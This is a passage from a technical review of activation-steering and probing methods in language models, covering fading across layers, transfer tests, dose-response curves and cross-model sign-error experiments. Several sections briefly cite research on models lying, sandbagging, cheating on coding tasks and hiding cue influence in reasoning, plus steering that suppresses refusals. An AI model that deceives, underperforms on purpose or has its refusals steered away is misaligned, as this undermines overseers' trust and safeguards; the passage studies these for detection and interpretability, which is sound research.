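The probes show that asking the question changes the state. Martorell and Bianchi found that, across eight models, the question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point before an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. For wellbeing, a difference of one standard deviation in the probe score went with a difference of 0.33 standard deviations in the rating when they read the probe after the question, but only 0.11 when they read it before.

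### Why a push can fade

Nothing erases a push automatically, because each layer adds its update to the residual stream. But later layers respond to the changed activation, and their responses can cancel the push. If δ is the change that reaches a layer, and the matrix J describes how that layer's update responds to small changes, the change that leaves the layer is

δ′ = δ + Jδ

The push shrinks if Jδ points against δ, grows if Jδ points the same way, and changes direction if Jδ points elsewhere. If every later layer cancels 10 percent of the push that reaches it, a push with 20 layers to go ends up at 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, of its original size, while one with 5 layers to go keeps 59 percent.

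A push can also be lost between tokens. Each token has its own residual stream, so a push at one token affects later tokens only through attention. If the answer token attends equally to 50 earlier tokens, a push at one of them contributes a fiftieth of what a push at all 50 would. This may be why steering before the question had so little effect on the ratings.

Researchers can check for fading by measuring how much the steered activation still differs from the unsteered one at each later layer and at the answer token. If the difference along the steering direction has disappeared, the null result is little evidence about whether the model uses that direction there. If the difference is still large at the answer token and the margin hasn't changed, fading can't explain the failure.

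Steering at several layers might compensate for fading, but it also raises the total dose. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, steering Qwen towards joy at layer 27 raised the average probability of joy by 0.02, while steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. They attribute this 26-fold gap mainly to position. But steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, and four effects of that size would add up to about 0.61. The difference between the effects at layers 18 and 27 was only about 1.4 standard errors, if the two estimates are independent.

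They also found that steering two layers at once often had a larger effect than the sum of steering each separately, in 8 of 12 pairs for joy. This can happen without any interaction inside the model. From a baseline probability of 5 percent, raising the logit by 1 adds 7.5 percentage points, but raising it by 2 adds 23. A fairer test of fading would split a fixed total steering strength across several layers and compare margins.

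### A lag during training

The lag in Xun's *Lagged Coupling* (2026) occurs over training steps, rather than between layers or tokens. Xun tested six models from the Pythia suite, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

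The models took much longer to use this information in their answers. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer margin rose from 0.524 at the first of these points to 0.909 at the last. Steering along the probe direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. The effect had the wrong sign in four early combinations and the right sign in one, where it was 2.49 standard deviations above the random-direction average. With 48 tests and a threshold of two standard deviations, chance alone would produce about one positive result.

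The results show that a variable can be readable long before the model uses it in its answers, but they don't show that the probe direction later becomes an effective steering vector. The early null results are unsurprising because a model that answers at chance has no decision to steer. The late null results are more informative because the 12-billion-parameter model could usually answer correctly by then. Xun's registered tests of the model size and training step at which these abilities appear were both inconclusive.

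Xun explains the weak steering by comparing two quantities. Headroom is the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction, and write-in is the effect of a unit push divided by headroom:

write-in = change in margin / headroom

Headroom grew by up to 57 times, while write-in never exceeded 0.11 percent. Xun concludes that the models represent the variable more and more strongly but increasingly ignore it. Write-in alone is not enough to support this, because it is a ratio that falls whenever headroom grows. If a unit push always raised the margin by 0.02 and headroom grew from 20 to 1,000, write-in would fall from 0.1 to 0.002 percent with no change in how the model responds. A unit push also becomes a smaller share of the natural variation as headroom grows. Xun reports that responses to stronger pushes were flat too, which is better evidence, but a fairer comparison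 would scale the push with headroom.

### From where steering works to where the model decides

Suppose a model computes a value at layer 5, carries it unchanged to layer 20 and uses it there to choose an answer. Steering the value at any layer from 5 to 19 changes the choice equally well, so noise could make any of those layers look best in an experiment. After layer 20, steering the value does nothing, but steering the answer the model computed from it still works. Successful steering at layer 10 or layer 24 would therefore be poor evidence that the model decides there.

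The layer where a push along the input stops working, layer 20 in this example, is more informative than the layer where it works best. But the effect can also disappear near the end of the model because few layers remain, so the researcher should predict that the cut-off will move with the layer where the decision is made. If the same model makes the decision at layer 15 on one task and layer 23 on another, steering should stop working about eight layers earlier on the first task. A cut-off at the same layer on both tasks would count against the prediction.

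Steering can work even where the model has apparently not yet reached the state it needs. Shih and colleagues steered successfully with function vectors at a layer and token where copying in the activation from a correct run had almost no effect.

The same copying test can check any claim about where a model makes a decision. The researcher takes two runs that end in opposite answers and copies the whole activation at the proposed layer and token from one into the other. If the choice is fixed there and nowhere else, the answer should change. If it doesn't, the choice may also be stored at other tokens. Copying the activations at all of these tokens together should then change the answer. If that also fails at a place where steering works, the steering effect isn't evidence that the model decides there.

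## What a new distribution has to change to test the claim

Steering may work only on prompts like those that produced the vector, even when it acts at the right layer and token. A test on new data can rule out a rival explanation only if the claim and the rival predict different results on that data. Held-out examples from the same source rarely meet this condition because they share the original examples' template, topic and answer format.

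In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1.000. But the same template had produced the lies in all three subjects, so a probe that recognised only the template would have scored just as well. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a stricter test that uses a different format of deception.

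### Five changes, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks five ways to change the test data. It assumes that each change includes the ones above it.

| What is new | Rival explanation it can exclude | Rival explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The vector fits quirks of individual examples | The vector fits anything the examples share |
| Wording | The vector depends on particular words or phrases | It depends on the answer format or layout |
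| Template | It depends on answer letters, their order or the layout | It depends on the topic or something else specific to the task |
| Task | It depends on the topic or the type of question | It depends on features of ordinary chat, such as short prompts |
| Setting | It depends on ordinary chat | It works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use |

*Rift* changed the topic without changing the template, so it skipped a row and the template explanation survived.

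A new distribution may need to change the wording of the prompts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites earlier probes for detecting malicious prompts that were over 98 percent accurate on familiar data but had learned trigger words and patterns typical of instructions. New items with the same trigger words wouldn't have exposed this. A new template can also expose a preference for an answer letter, as Gao and colleagues did by reassigning the labels.

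*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives an example of a rival explanation that only a new task can rule out. The probes estimated how well someone writes in a foreign language. Exams often set different topics for different levels, so a probe could estimate the level from the topic. Holding out a whole collection of texts lowers the probe's score if this shortcut fails on the new texts, although the probe can still learn the shortcut in training.

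The sceptics' main objection still applies in a new setting, because steering can transfer along a direction that the model hardly uses. Successful transfer supports the mechanism claim only if ablating the direction in the new setting also changes the behaviour.

### Transfer across prompts in 2024

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why same-source tests are weak. Any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance, so a direction can have a consistent effect on similar inputs but a different effect on others. For example, adding a little to x raises x² near x = 1 but lowers it near x = −1.

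They built difference-of-means vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about behaviour and personality, for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They measured the margin at seven steering strengths and used the slope of the best-fitting line as the measure of steerability. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

The effect of steering varied a lot across held-out items from the same dataset, which the average slope didn't show. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the items in the wrong direction. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A and others when it was B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training examples. A prediction about new data should therefore state the share of items that will move in the right direction, as well as the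 average slope.

Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system message or before the user's question. Datasets that steered well with one prompt mostly steered well with another, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. But a rank correlation doesn't show how much of the effect carried over, since it would still be 1 if every effect fell by half. For that, they defined relative steerability:

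relative steerability = (slope in setting B of the vector from A) / (slope in setting B of the vector from B)

Suppose a vector has a slope of 1.4 in the setting where it was built and 0.6 in a new one. If a vector built in the new setting also has a slope of 0.6 there, relative steerability is 1, and the first vector has transferred as well as could be expected. If the new vector has a slope of 1.2, relative steerability is 0.5, and something specific to the first setting probably contributed to the original effect.

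Vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between relative steerability and the difference in margins. All of these tests kept the same questions and multiple-choice format, so they mainly checked transfer to new wording. Braun later linked the variation between datasets to how well each dataset's training examples agree with one another. Other researchers have since changed the template, the task and the setting.

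### Telling a bad vector from a setting where steering fails

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) separated two questions that a single transfer test combines: whether steering works at all in a setting, and whether a vector from another setting works there. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They then steered the models towards mentioning the cue in their reasoning, and put the results for every combination of training and test dataset in a matrix.

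In Gemma-3 12B, steering vectors built and tested on the same dataset raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on the benchmark MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Vectors built on other datasets did about as well as those built on the test dataset itself. Because even a vector built on GPQA did no better there than the MMLU vector, a researcher who tested only the MMLU vector on GPQA might wrongly attribute the smaller effect to the vector.

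A vector can also fail on the dataset it came from but work on another. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering had a clear effect only on GPQA, but vectors from all three datasets worked there. A null result on the original dataset therefore doesn't prove that the vector is useless.

If the test setting determines the effect across the matrix, the vectors may share a direction that matters, or any disturbance of that size may make the model mention the cue more often. Adding a row of random vectors would distinguish these explanations. Some other evidence favours a shared direction. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors for three of the four types of cue had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. On MMLU, the share of cue-following answers that didn't mention the cue also fell from 31 to 5 percent with steering, while the model followed the cue about as often as before, so the vector didn't just make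 the cue more influential.

### Eight templates for each of twelve tasks

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether function vectors work on new templates. The twelve tasks included giving a word's antonym, a country's capital and a noun's plural. Each had eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". Nadaf built a vector for each template from the difference between prompts with correct and incorrect examples of the task. Nadaf then tested each vector on the other seven templates, giving 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 in total across six models with seven to nine billion parameters.

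The table shows accuracy for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how much of the gain over the unsteered model carried over.

| Task | No steering | Vector's own template | Other templates | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 111% |
| Antonyms | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 102% |
| Capitals | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 94% |
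| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 75% |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 35% |

Nadaf's conclusion that accuracy barely falls on new templates holds for most tasks, but translation lost about two thirds of its gain from steering. That loss is easy to miss because the unsteered model already translated fairly well. In all six models, vectors transferred no better between templates of the same style than between templates of different styles, such as a question and a formula, which is good evidence against the idea that the vectors depend on layout. Once the task was known, the cosine between two templates' vectors barely helped to predict transfer.

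Every template still names its task, so a vector could work by making the model respond directly to whatever task the prompt names. Using one task's vector on another task's prompts would test this. This explanation is plausible because Shih and colleagues' translation vector worked at least as well on the past-tense task as the past-tense vector did.

### Predictions that missed in the same direction

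Nadaf had registered a predicted range for each task's accuracy on the vector's own template. The average over the six models was above the range for all twelve tasks. Nadaf marked six of the predictions as falsified and the other six as partly confirmed. For plurals, the predicted accuracy was 0.30 to 0.50 and the result was 0.96. Converting words to capital letters was meant to be a negative control, with a predicted accuracy of at most 0.05, but accuracy reached 0.47.

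Averaged over the six models, accuracy without steering was already 0.62 for plurals and 0.60 for translation, above the ranges Nadaf predicted for accuracy with steering. Nadaf also reported the best accuracy over all doses and layers, which pushes results upwards. The failed predictions show that Nadaf misjudged how hard the tasks were, but they aren't evidence against transfer, which the ranges did not cover.

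Nadaf also expected to find tasks where the logit lens could read the correct answer but steering didn't work, and this prediction failed too. It happened in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 others, steering worked although the lens couldn't read the answer. Both worked in 58 cases, and neither worked in 1. The lens counted as successful if the correct token was among its top ten candidates for more than 10 percent of prompts at some layer, and steering did if accuracy exceeded 10 percent.

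The contrast between 10 and 3 is weaker than it looks. The count for steering seems to use each task's best template. If we apply the threshold to the average over templates instead and leave the lens results unchanged, the counts become 9 and 8. Nadaf also applied the lens to unsteered runs, and in 7 of the 10 cases the unsteered model answered fewer than 10 percent of questions correctly, so there was little for the lens to detect.

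The scoring also differed. For most tasks, a steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens covered only the next token. This may be why the lens detected almost nothing even in some successfully steered runs. The 10 cases still suggest that Billa's rule, which predicts little effect where the lens doesn't detect the answer, doesn't extend to vectors that set a task. They don't show that a trained probe would have failed, because Nadaf didn't use one for this comparison.

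### Leaving out a whole condition

A probe can predict behaviour well without detecting anything about the behaviour itself. Suppose a model cheats in 80 percent of runs under prompt A and 20 percent under prompt B, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only which prompt was used scores every A run 1 and every B run 0. A random cheating run scores higher than a random honest run when the first comes from A and the second from B, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The scores tie with probability 0.32, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 across all runs, but only 0.5 within either prompt.

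Ordinary cross-validation can't detect this problem because it splits the examples at random, so prompts A and B appear in both the training and test data. Leave-one-condition-out validation trains the probe on all conditions but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each condition.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applied this idea to probes that detect malicious prompts from the activations of four models. Ordinary cross-validation overstated performance by 8 to 16 percentage points compared with leaving out whole datasets. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from raw activations with 89 percent accuracy, so the probes could have used dataset identity as a shortcut. But tests did not find that such shortcuts caused the gap, as *Prompted to Discriminate* notes. A new dataset may also contain kinds of attack that were absent from the probe's training data.

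*Emotion steering moves cheat*, an independent study of Gemma-2-2B, gives a more extreme example. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post as machine-written, so it serves here only as an illustration. It reports probes that predicted whether the model would cheat on a coding task, in 17 conditions that differed in scenario and steering. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 when training and test examples came from the same conditions, 0.71 to 0.82 on another batch of samples, and 0.49 to 0.52 on an unseen condition. A probe that only recognised which condition an example came from would produce this pattern.

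A probe can score poorly on an unseen condition even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe trained on other data had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 using only 100 directions from the activations. The first probe used the wrong direction, although the second score comes from ordinary cross-validation and may partly reflect shortcuts. The metric also has to suit new data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends AUROC over accuracy because a threshold set on familiar examples may be wrong for new ones even if the probe still ranks them correctly.

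The same method works for steering. The researcher leaves out one condition, computes the vector and chooses the layer and dose using the others, then steers on the one left out. Doing this for each of 17 conditions gives 17 tests of transfer, no matter how many examples each condition contains.

### Potency and efficacy

Changing the setting can also change the dose that a vector needs. Researchers often summarise transfer by dividing the steering effect in the new setting by the effect in the old one, but this ratio can change with the dose. Pharmacologists separate two properties of a drug that are useful here:

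E = Emax·α / (EC50 + α)

E is the effect at dose α, Emax is the largest possible effect, and EC50 is the dose that produces half of Emax. Emax measures efficacy. A lower EC50 means higher potency, because a smaller dose is enough to reach half of Emax.

Suppose a vector has an Emax of 0.4 and an EC50 of 2 in chat, but an Emax of 0.8 and an EC50 of 6 when the model acts as an agent, calling tools over several turns.

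| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Agent / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

At dose 2, steering seems to transfer perfectly, even though its maximum effect has doubled and reaching half that maximum takes three times the dose. A test at dose 1 would suggest that the agent weakens steering, while a test at dose 18 would suggest that the agent strengthens it.

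*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* measured responses over a range of doses in both settings and found this problem. In all five combinations of model and steering goal that could be scored, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. The paper also fitted S-shaped curves, more flexible than the formula above, with their own baseline and steepness, and compared their midpoints. In Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint rose from a dose of 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for one of the two steering goals. Yet at one dose for each model, the two models' ratios were almost the same, at 1.00 and 1.04.

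The increase in Llama is less certain than the decrease in Qwen. Under a stricter registered rule for excluding high doses, the interval for the Llama increase runs from slightly below zero to 1.6, and no other model showed a clear increase. The highest effects in the two settings differed by at most 0.013, but the researcher doesn't conclude that efficacy was unchanged, because where steering suppresses refusals, both curves end near zero refusals, which could hide a difference.

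The researcher also checked two simpler explanations for the shifts. The first is that activations in the agent were 9 to 14 percent shorter than in chat, so the same dose was a larger push relative to them. That alone should lower the midpoint slightly in every model, but Qwen's fell by 37 percent and Llama's rose. The second is that a vector built from chat prompts fits agents badly. To test this, the researcher rebuilt the vector from agent prompts in one model and ran it alongside the original. The midpoint was lower in the agent in all 20 usable comparisons across both vectors, though the researcher doesn't count these as 20 independent results.

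Very high steering doses can produce a false shift in the fitted midpoint. In OLMo-2-7B, the fitted midpoint for one goal rose by 20.4, while the dose at which the observed response crossed halfway fell by 3.6. The researcher excluded this result because the agent's text had broken down at the highest doses, which reversed the curve.

### What a failed transfer refutes

A vector may fail in a new setting because the dose is wrong there or because the model uses the direction at a different layer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges the second problem in its main transfer test, which evaluated probes at the layer that had worked best in the original domain. The margins may also have no room to move in the new setting, or no vector may work there. Any of these explanations could be used to excuse a failed test, so the researcher has to list the checks in advance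 and say what each result will mean.

Suppose the hypothetical direction v for agreement with false statements worked in chat at layer 14 with a strength of two standard deviations, and the claim is that agents use it too. The table lists the checks in order for one possible plan.

| Result in the agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 150 items have unsteered margins between −1.4 and +1.4 | No verdict, because the assumed baseline was wrong |
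| A vector built from agent examples has no effect at any tested dose or layer | No verdict on v, because steering doesn't work there |
| v passes at layer 14 and two standard deviations | The transfer prediction passes in full |
| v passes at layer 14, but only at another dose | The prediction about dose fails, and the direction survives |
| v passes only at another layer | The prediction about the site fails, and the direction survives |
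| v does no better than random directions anywhere, but the agent's own vector works | The claim that v controls the behaviour in both settings fails |

The fourth and fifth rows give the claim extra chances to pass, so the controls need the same chances. If the researcher tries three doses at each of three layers, a useless direction with a 5 percent chance of passing each test has about a 37 percent chance of passing at least one, assuming the tests are independent. The fair comparison is between the best of nine results for v and the best of nine for each random direction. A dose or layer chosen this way also needs confirmation on new agent examples, because it was not part of the original prediction.

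The last row refutes the mechanism as a general claim, because a direction that the model uses in both settings should affect both. It doesn't refute a claim that covers only chat, since the model may still use v there, and the agent may represent the same property along another direction.

Ablating v in the agent tests the mechanism more directly than steering along v does. If ablation had no effect, that would count against the mechanism even if steering had transferred perfectly, unless a registered test showed that the agent has redundant copies.

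## What success or failure in another model shows

Tests of a steering vector in many settings may still cover only one model. Testing the claim in a second model is harder because the vector usually can't be reused there. The two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if the numbers match, the same direction can carry different information. The researcher therefore repeats the procedure that produced the vector in the new model. If steering then fails, the claim may be false in that model, or the procedure may have chosen a poor direction, layer or steering strength.

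### Which claims a second model can refute

A result from another model cannot refute the claim that Llama uses direction v to choose between plus and minus, because that claim is only about Llama. Whether it refutes the claim that language models use a direction like v depends on how general that claim is.

| Claim | What a fair failure in a second model does | What a success does |
|---|---|---|
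| This model uses the direction | Leaves the claim standing | Adds little |
| Every model uses such a direction | Refutes the claim | Leaves the claim standing after one more test |
| Most models use such a direction | Lowers the estimated share of models | Raises the estimated share of models |
| A measurement, such as where the choice appears, is enough to predict that steering works | Refutes the claim, if the measurement was the same in both models | Supports the claim only if the measurement could have predicted a failure |

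For example, the capitulation direction mattered in Qwen 7B but had no clear effect in Llama 8B. This result counts against the second claim but not against the first, which is about Qwen.

A few successes support a general claim only weakly. If a share p of all models have a property, five models chosen at random will all have it with probability p⁵, which is 5 percent when p is 0.55. Five successes out of five therefore rule out only shares below about 55 percent. In practice the evidence is weaker still, because researchers don't choose models at random and many models have similar designs and training data.

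### Matching the layer, dose and baseline

Layer numbers are not comparable between models of different depths, so researchers often match relative depth. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) studied Gemma 2 models with 26, 42 and 46 layers. Hollowell registered a rule that chose the layer two thirds of the way through each model, which gave layers 17, 28 and 31.

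The same depth in two models may correspond to different stages of processing. Hollowell converted vectors for emotions into token scores and looked for the layer where an emotion's own name entered the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens. The typical name was there at layer 0 in the two smaller model sizes, but entered only at layer 23, halfway through, in the largest. It is fairer to search every model in the same way, with the same number of candidate layers, and then test the chosen layer on held-out cases.

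A failure to transfer may also depend on the steering strength. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a probe direction for cognitive biases controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a sibling with the same architecture that had been trained to reason. Using the same protocol for both models is a fair test of whether that protocol transfers, but the reasoning model might respond to stronger steering along the same kind of direction.

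How to match steering strength depends on the claim. To test whether a model uses a direction in ordinary runs, a researcher can steer each model by the same number of standard deviations of its ordinary activations. To compare how well two directions control behaviour, it makes more sense to match their side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did within each model.

Starting margins also matter, because steering of perfectly matched strength still flips fewer answers in a model whose margins are larger to begin with. The researcher can compare changes in margin instead of flips, or compare flips only among cases with similar starting margins.

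### Sign errors in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* applied the same procedure to five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The models calculated determinants of 4×4 matrices and solved integrals by parts, two tasks in which a single sign error can make the answer wrong. In one case, Qwen wrote a minus where the third term of a determinant needed a plus, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83.

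The researchers collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions. They used 1,000 of these, the discovery batch, to choose layers and set pass marks, and held out the other 2,253. They replayed each solution, up to the sign, through the model that wrote it. At every layer, they used the logit lens to measure how much higher the sign the model had written scored than the alternative. They counted the sign as a late decision if this margin was largest in the last quarter of the layers.

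They also built a direction for the minus sign by subtracting the unembedding matrix's row for "+" from its row for "−", adjusting for the model's final rescaling and setting the length to 1. At two late layers, they changed the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately:

output′ = output − α(output·d)d

where d is the direction. With α = 1, this removes the component along d. With α = 3, the strongest dose in the main experiment, it reverses the component and doubles its size.

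The table shows the share of late decisions among confirmed errors, which are errors with a final margin of at least 2 logits. It also shows how α = 3 affected held-out errors where the model had written a minus.

| Model | Task | Late decisions | Signs flipped | Average change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Determinants | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | −5.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Integrals | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) | −4.0 |
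| Mistral-Small-24B | Determinants | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | −1.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Integrals | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) | −6.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | Determinants | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | −9.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | Integrals | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) | −15.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Determinants | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Integrals | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) | −20.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Determinants | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | −8.1 |
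| Qwen-2.5-72B | Integrals | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) | −7.2 |

The decision appeared to come late in 70 to 100 percent of confirmed errors, but steering flipped from 4 to 93 percent of signs. We therefore can't predict how many answers a given α will change from where the decision appears alone.

The finding of late decisions is weaker than it appears from the percentages. Only 703 of the 1,080 determinant errors were confirmed. Among all held-out determinant errors, the share of late decisions was 95 percent in Phi but 79 percent in Llama, 61 percent in Qwen and 52 percent in Mistral. Four of the five models also decided late on all 48 simple subtractions and answered every one correctly. Lateness may be typical of how a model writes any sign, and it varied so little in the main comparison that it could hardly have predicted large differences in steering.

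The flip rates also depend on which errors are counted. Mistral made 132 held-out determinant errors, counting both plus and minus, that were eligible for steering. In 52 of them, the replayed model no longer favoured the sign it had originally written, so they could not flip under the researchers' definition. Steering flipped 46 errors, which is 35 percent of the 132 but 58 percent of the 80 that could flip. In Qwen, a filter for signs whose margin peaked in the first few layers removed 48 of the 73 held-out determinant errors with a minus, although the researchers found that such early peaks were artefacts in Qwen.

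### A direction for minus signs, not for errors

If the direction represented error, removing it would correct wrong minus signs and leave correct ones unchanged. The researchers tested this by applying the same edit to correct solutions. These are the results for determinants at α = 3, with the discovery and held-out batches combined.

| Model | Wrong minus signs flipped | Correct minus signs flipped | Correct plus signs flipped |
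|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen | 28% | 42% | 0% |

In every model except Phi, the edit flipped a larger share of correct minus signs than of wrong ones. In Llama, it flipped 42 wrong minus signs and 131 correct ones but left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. This refutes the claim that the direction encodes error. In Mistral, the edit also changed most of the correct plus signs, so it wasn't specific to minus signs.

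One result for integrals looks more like the effect of an error direction. In Qwen, the edit flipped 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and none of 50 correct ones. But the correct signs may have had larger margins. The researchers could check this by comparing correct and wrong signs that start with the same margin.

The way the researchers built the direction d made the overall result likely. Pushing against the difference between the rows for "−" and "+" lowers the score for minus relative to plus, whether or not the minus is correct. Building d this way also made the random-direction control easy to beat. A random direction of matched size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs, so general disruption can't explain the flips. But a random direction barely affects the difference between two particular logits, so the control would give almost the same result even if the models never used d.

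Ablation provides better evidence that Llama and Qwen use the sign component, but it doesn't show that all five models do. When the researchers removed the component from five late layers, the average margin on held-out determinant errors fell by 4.3 logits in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. Removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the margin by only 0.7 and 0.4.

### What the 23 passes have in common

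The researchers registered six predictions for each model, in a separate document with its own pass marks. One prediction for Gemma lost its pass mark before any measurement, which left 29 to score. Of these, 23 passed, including all six for Llama and all six for Phi, but only one of the five for Gemma.

That total combines tests of different claims. The table shows the criterion for passing the steering prediction in each model. Each result is the share of held-out determinant errors, among those the registered rule counted, that flipped at α = 3.

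| Model | Main requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | At least 5% of signs flip | 27% | Pass |
| Mistral | At least 20% flip on determinants and 40% on integrals | 58% | Pass |
| Phi | At most 10% flip | 4% | Pass |
| Llama | The margin falls steadily with dose | 44% | Pass, exploratory |
| Qwen | The margin falls steadily with dose | 24% | Pass |

Phi passed because steering flipped few signs. Yet its average margin fell by 8.0 logits while the random control stayed near zero, so the same result would probably have counted as a success for steering under Llama's requirement. The five passes therefore don't show that one prediction held in all five models. A registered test of a general claim needs the same requirement for every model, even if the layers and doses differ.

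Most of the predictions that failed on Gemma failed narrowly. For example, removing the sign component lowered the margin by 1.2 logits instead of the required 1.5. The researchers attribute these near misses to having frozen layers 55 and 58 before they learned that 58 and 60 were better. But another appendix says that layers 58 and 60 were the frozen layers and were used for steering. If the researchers added layer 60 after seeing held-out results, Gemma's flip rates don't count as a registered success. The only prediction that failed on Qwen was about which side of the direction minus signs would fall on, and the order was the reverse of the one predicted.

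### Why so few of Phi's signs flipped

Phi's results fit a saturated baseline, meaning that most of its margins were too large for the standard doses to reverse. On determinant errors in the discovery batch, its median margin was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and less in Mistral. On integrals, 29 of its 40 errors had margins of at least 28 logits. The strongest standard dose reduced Phi's margins to a little over half their original size, and only the two smallest, 3.5 and 3.75 logits, changed sign.

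Under the registered rule for counting determinant errors, the same α lowered the average margin by 7.2 logits in Llama and 8.0 in Phi, but it flipped 44 percent of signs in Llama and 4 percent in Phi. The direction therefore controlled the margin about as well in Phi as in Llama. A large margin doesn't always prevent flips. Llama's held-out errors on integrals had an average margin of 14.6 logits, but steering lowered the margin by more than that and flipped nearly all the minus signs.

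Higher doses also worked in Phi. At α = 12, steering one layer flipped 29 of 40 signs on integrals, with an average push of 31.3 logits. When the researchers instead set the dose for each error separately, based on how its margin had responded to earlier doses, steering two layers flipped 5 of 10 signs on determinants and 2 of 6 on integrals. Random directions flipped none. The Phi results are therefore evidence against the claim that a fixed α flips many answers in every model, but not against the claim that the direction can control the choice.

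The researchers also attribute Phi's low flip rate to redundancy, saying that about 15 layers write the sign, but the evidence for this is much weaker. If those layers write the sign together, replacing all their outputs with averages should greatly reduce the margin, but it fell by only 1.3 logits on determinants and rose by 2.2 on integrals. Removing the sign component from the five layers the researchers had identified lowered the determinant margin by 0.2, compared with 2.7 for random sets of five layers.

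Replacing a layer's output with an average could hide a constant push towards minus. About 88 percent of Phi's errors had a minus, so if the averages came from similar cases, they would keep most of that push. Averages from equal numbers of plus and minus cases would make a better test.

### Where the forecast for Phi came from

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* says the researchers predicted Phi's low flip rate before measuring it. They did register the null before scoring the held-out cases, but they had no basis for it in the location of the decision. Phi's decisions appeared late, as they did in the models where steering worked, so location alone would have suggested that steering would work in Phi too.

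The forecast more likely came from earlier interventions on Phi itself. Removing the sign component from Phi's identified layers had already failed in the discovery batch, which the researchers used to set their pass marks. The removal raised the average margin by 0.4 logits on determinants and 1.6 on integrals. Steering in the discovery batch had flipped only 1 of 51 and 1 of 40 minus signs, although the researchers do not say whether they ran this test before they froze the predictions on 15 September. By that date, they had also committed Qwen's held-out results.

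The registered prediction of a null result is still a success, because it shows that Phi's behaviour carried over to new problems. But the prediction was based on earlier problems in the same model, so it can't show that researchers can identify a model like Phi without intervening on it.

Meeting the pass marks also would not establish the stronger claim that the model with the latest decisions would steer least. The pass mark was at least 5 percent of signs flipped for Gemma and at most 10 percent for Phi, so both could be met even if Phi steered more than Gemma, for example at 9 percent compared with 6. Phi's lead in late decisions was also small. It had 97 percent to Mistral's 95 on determinants, and it tied with Qwen on integrals.

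### Stamps and amplifiers

The researchers propose a further explanation, in which the late layers act as either a stamp or an amplifier. A stamp pushes towards minus whichever sign the model writes, while an amplifier pushes towards the sign the model is already writing. They conclude that subtraction works on stamps but that amplifiers resist it.

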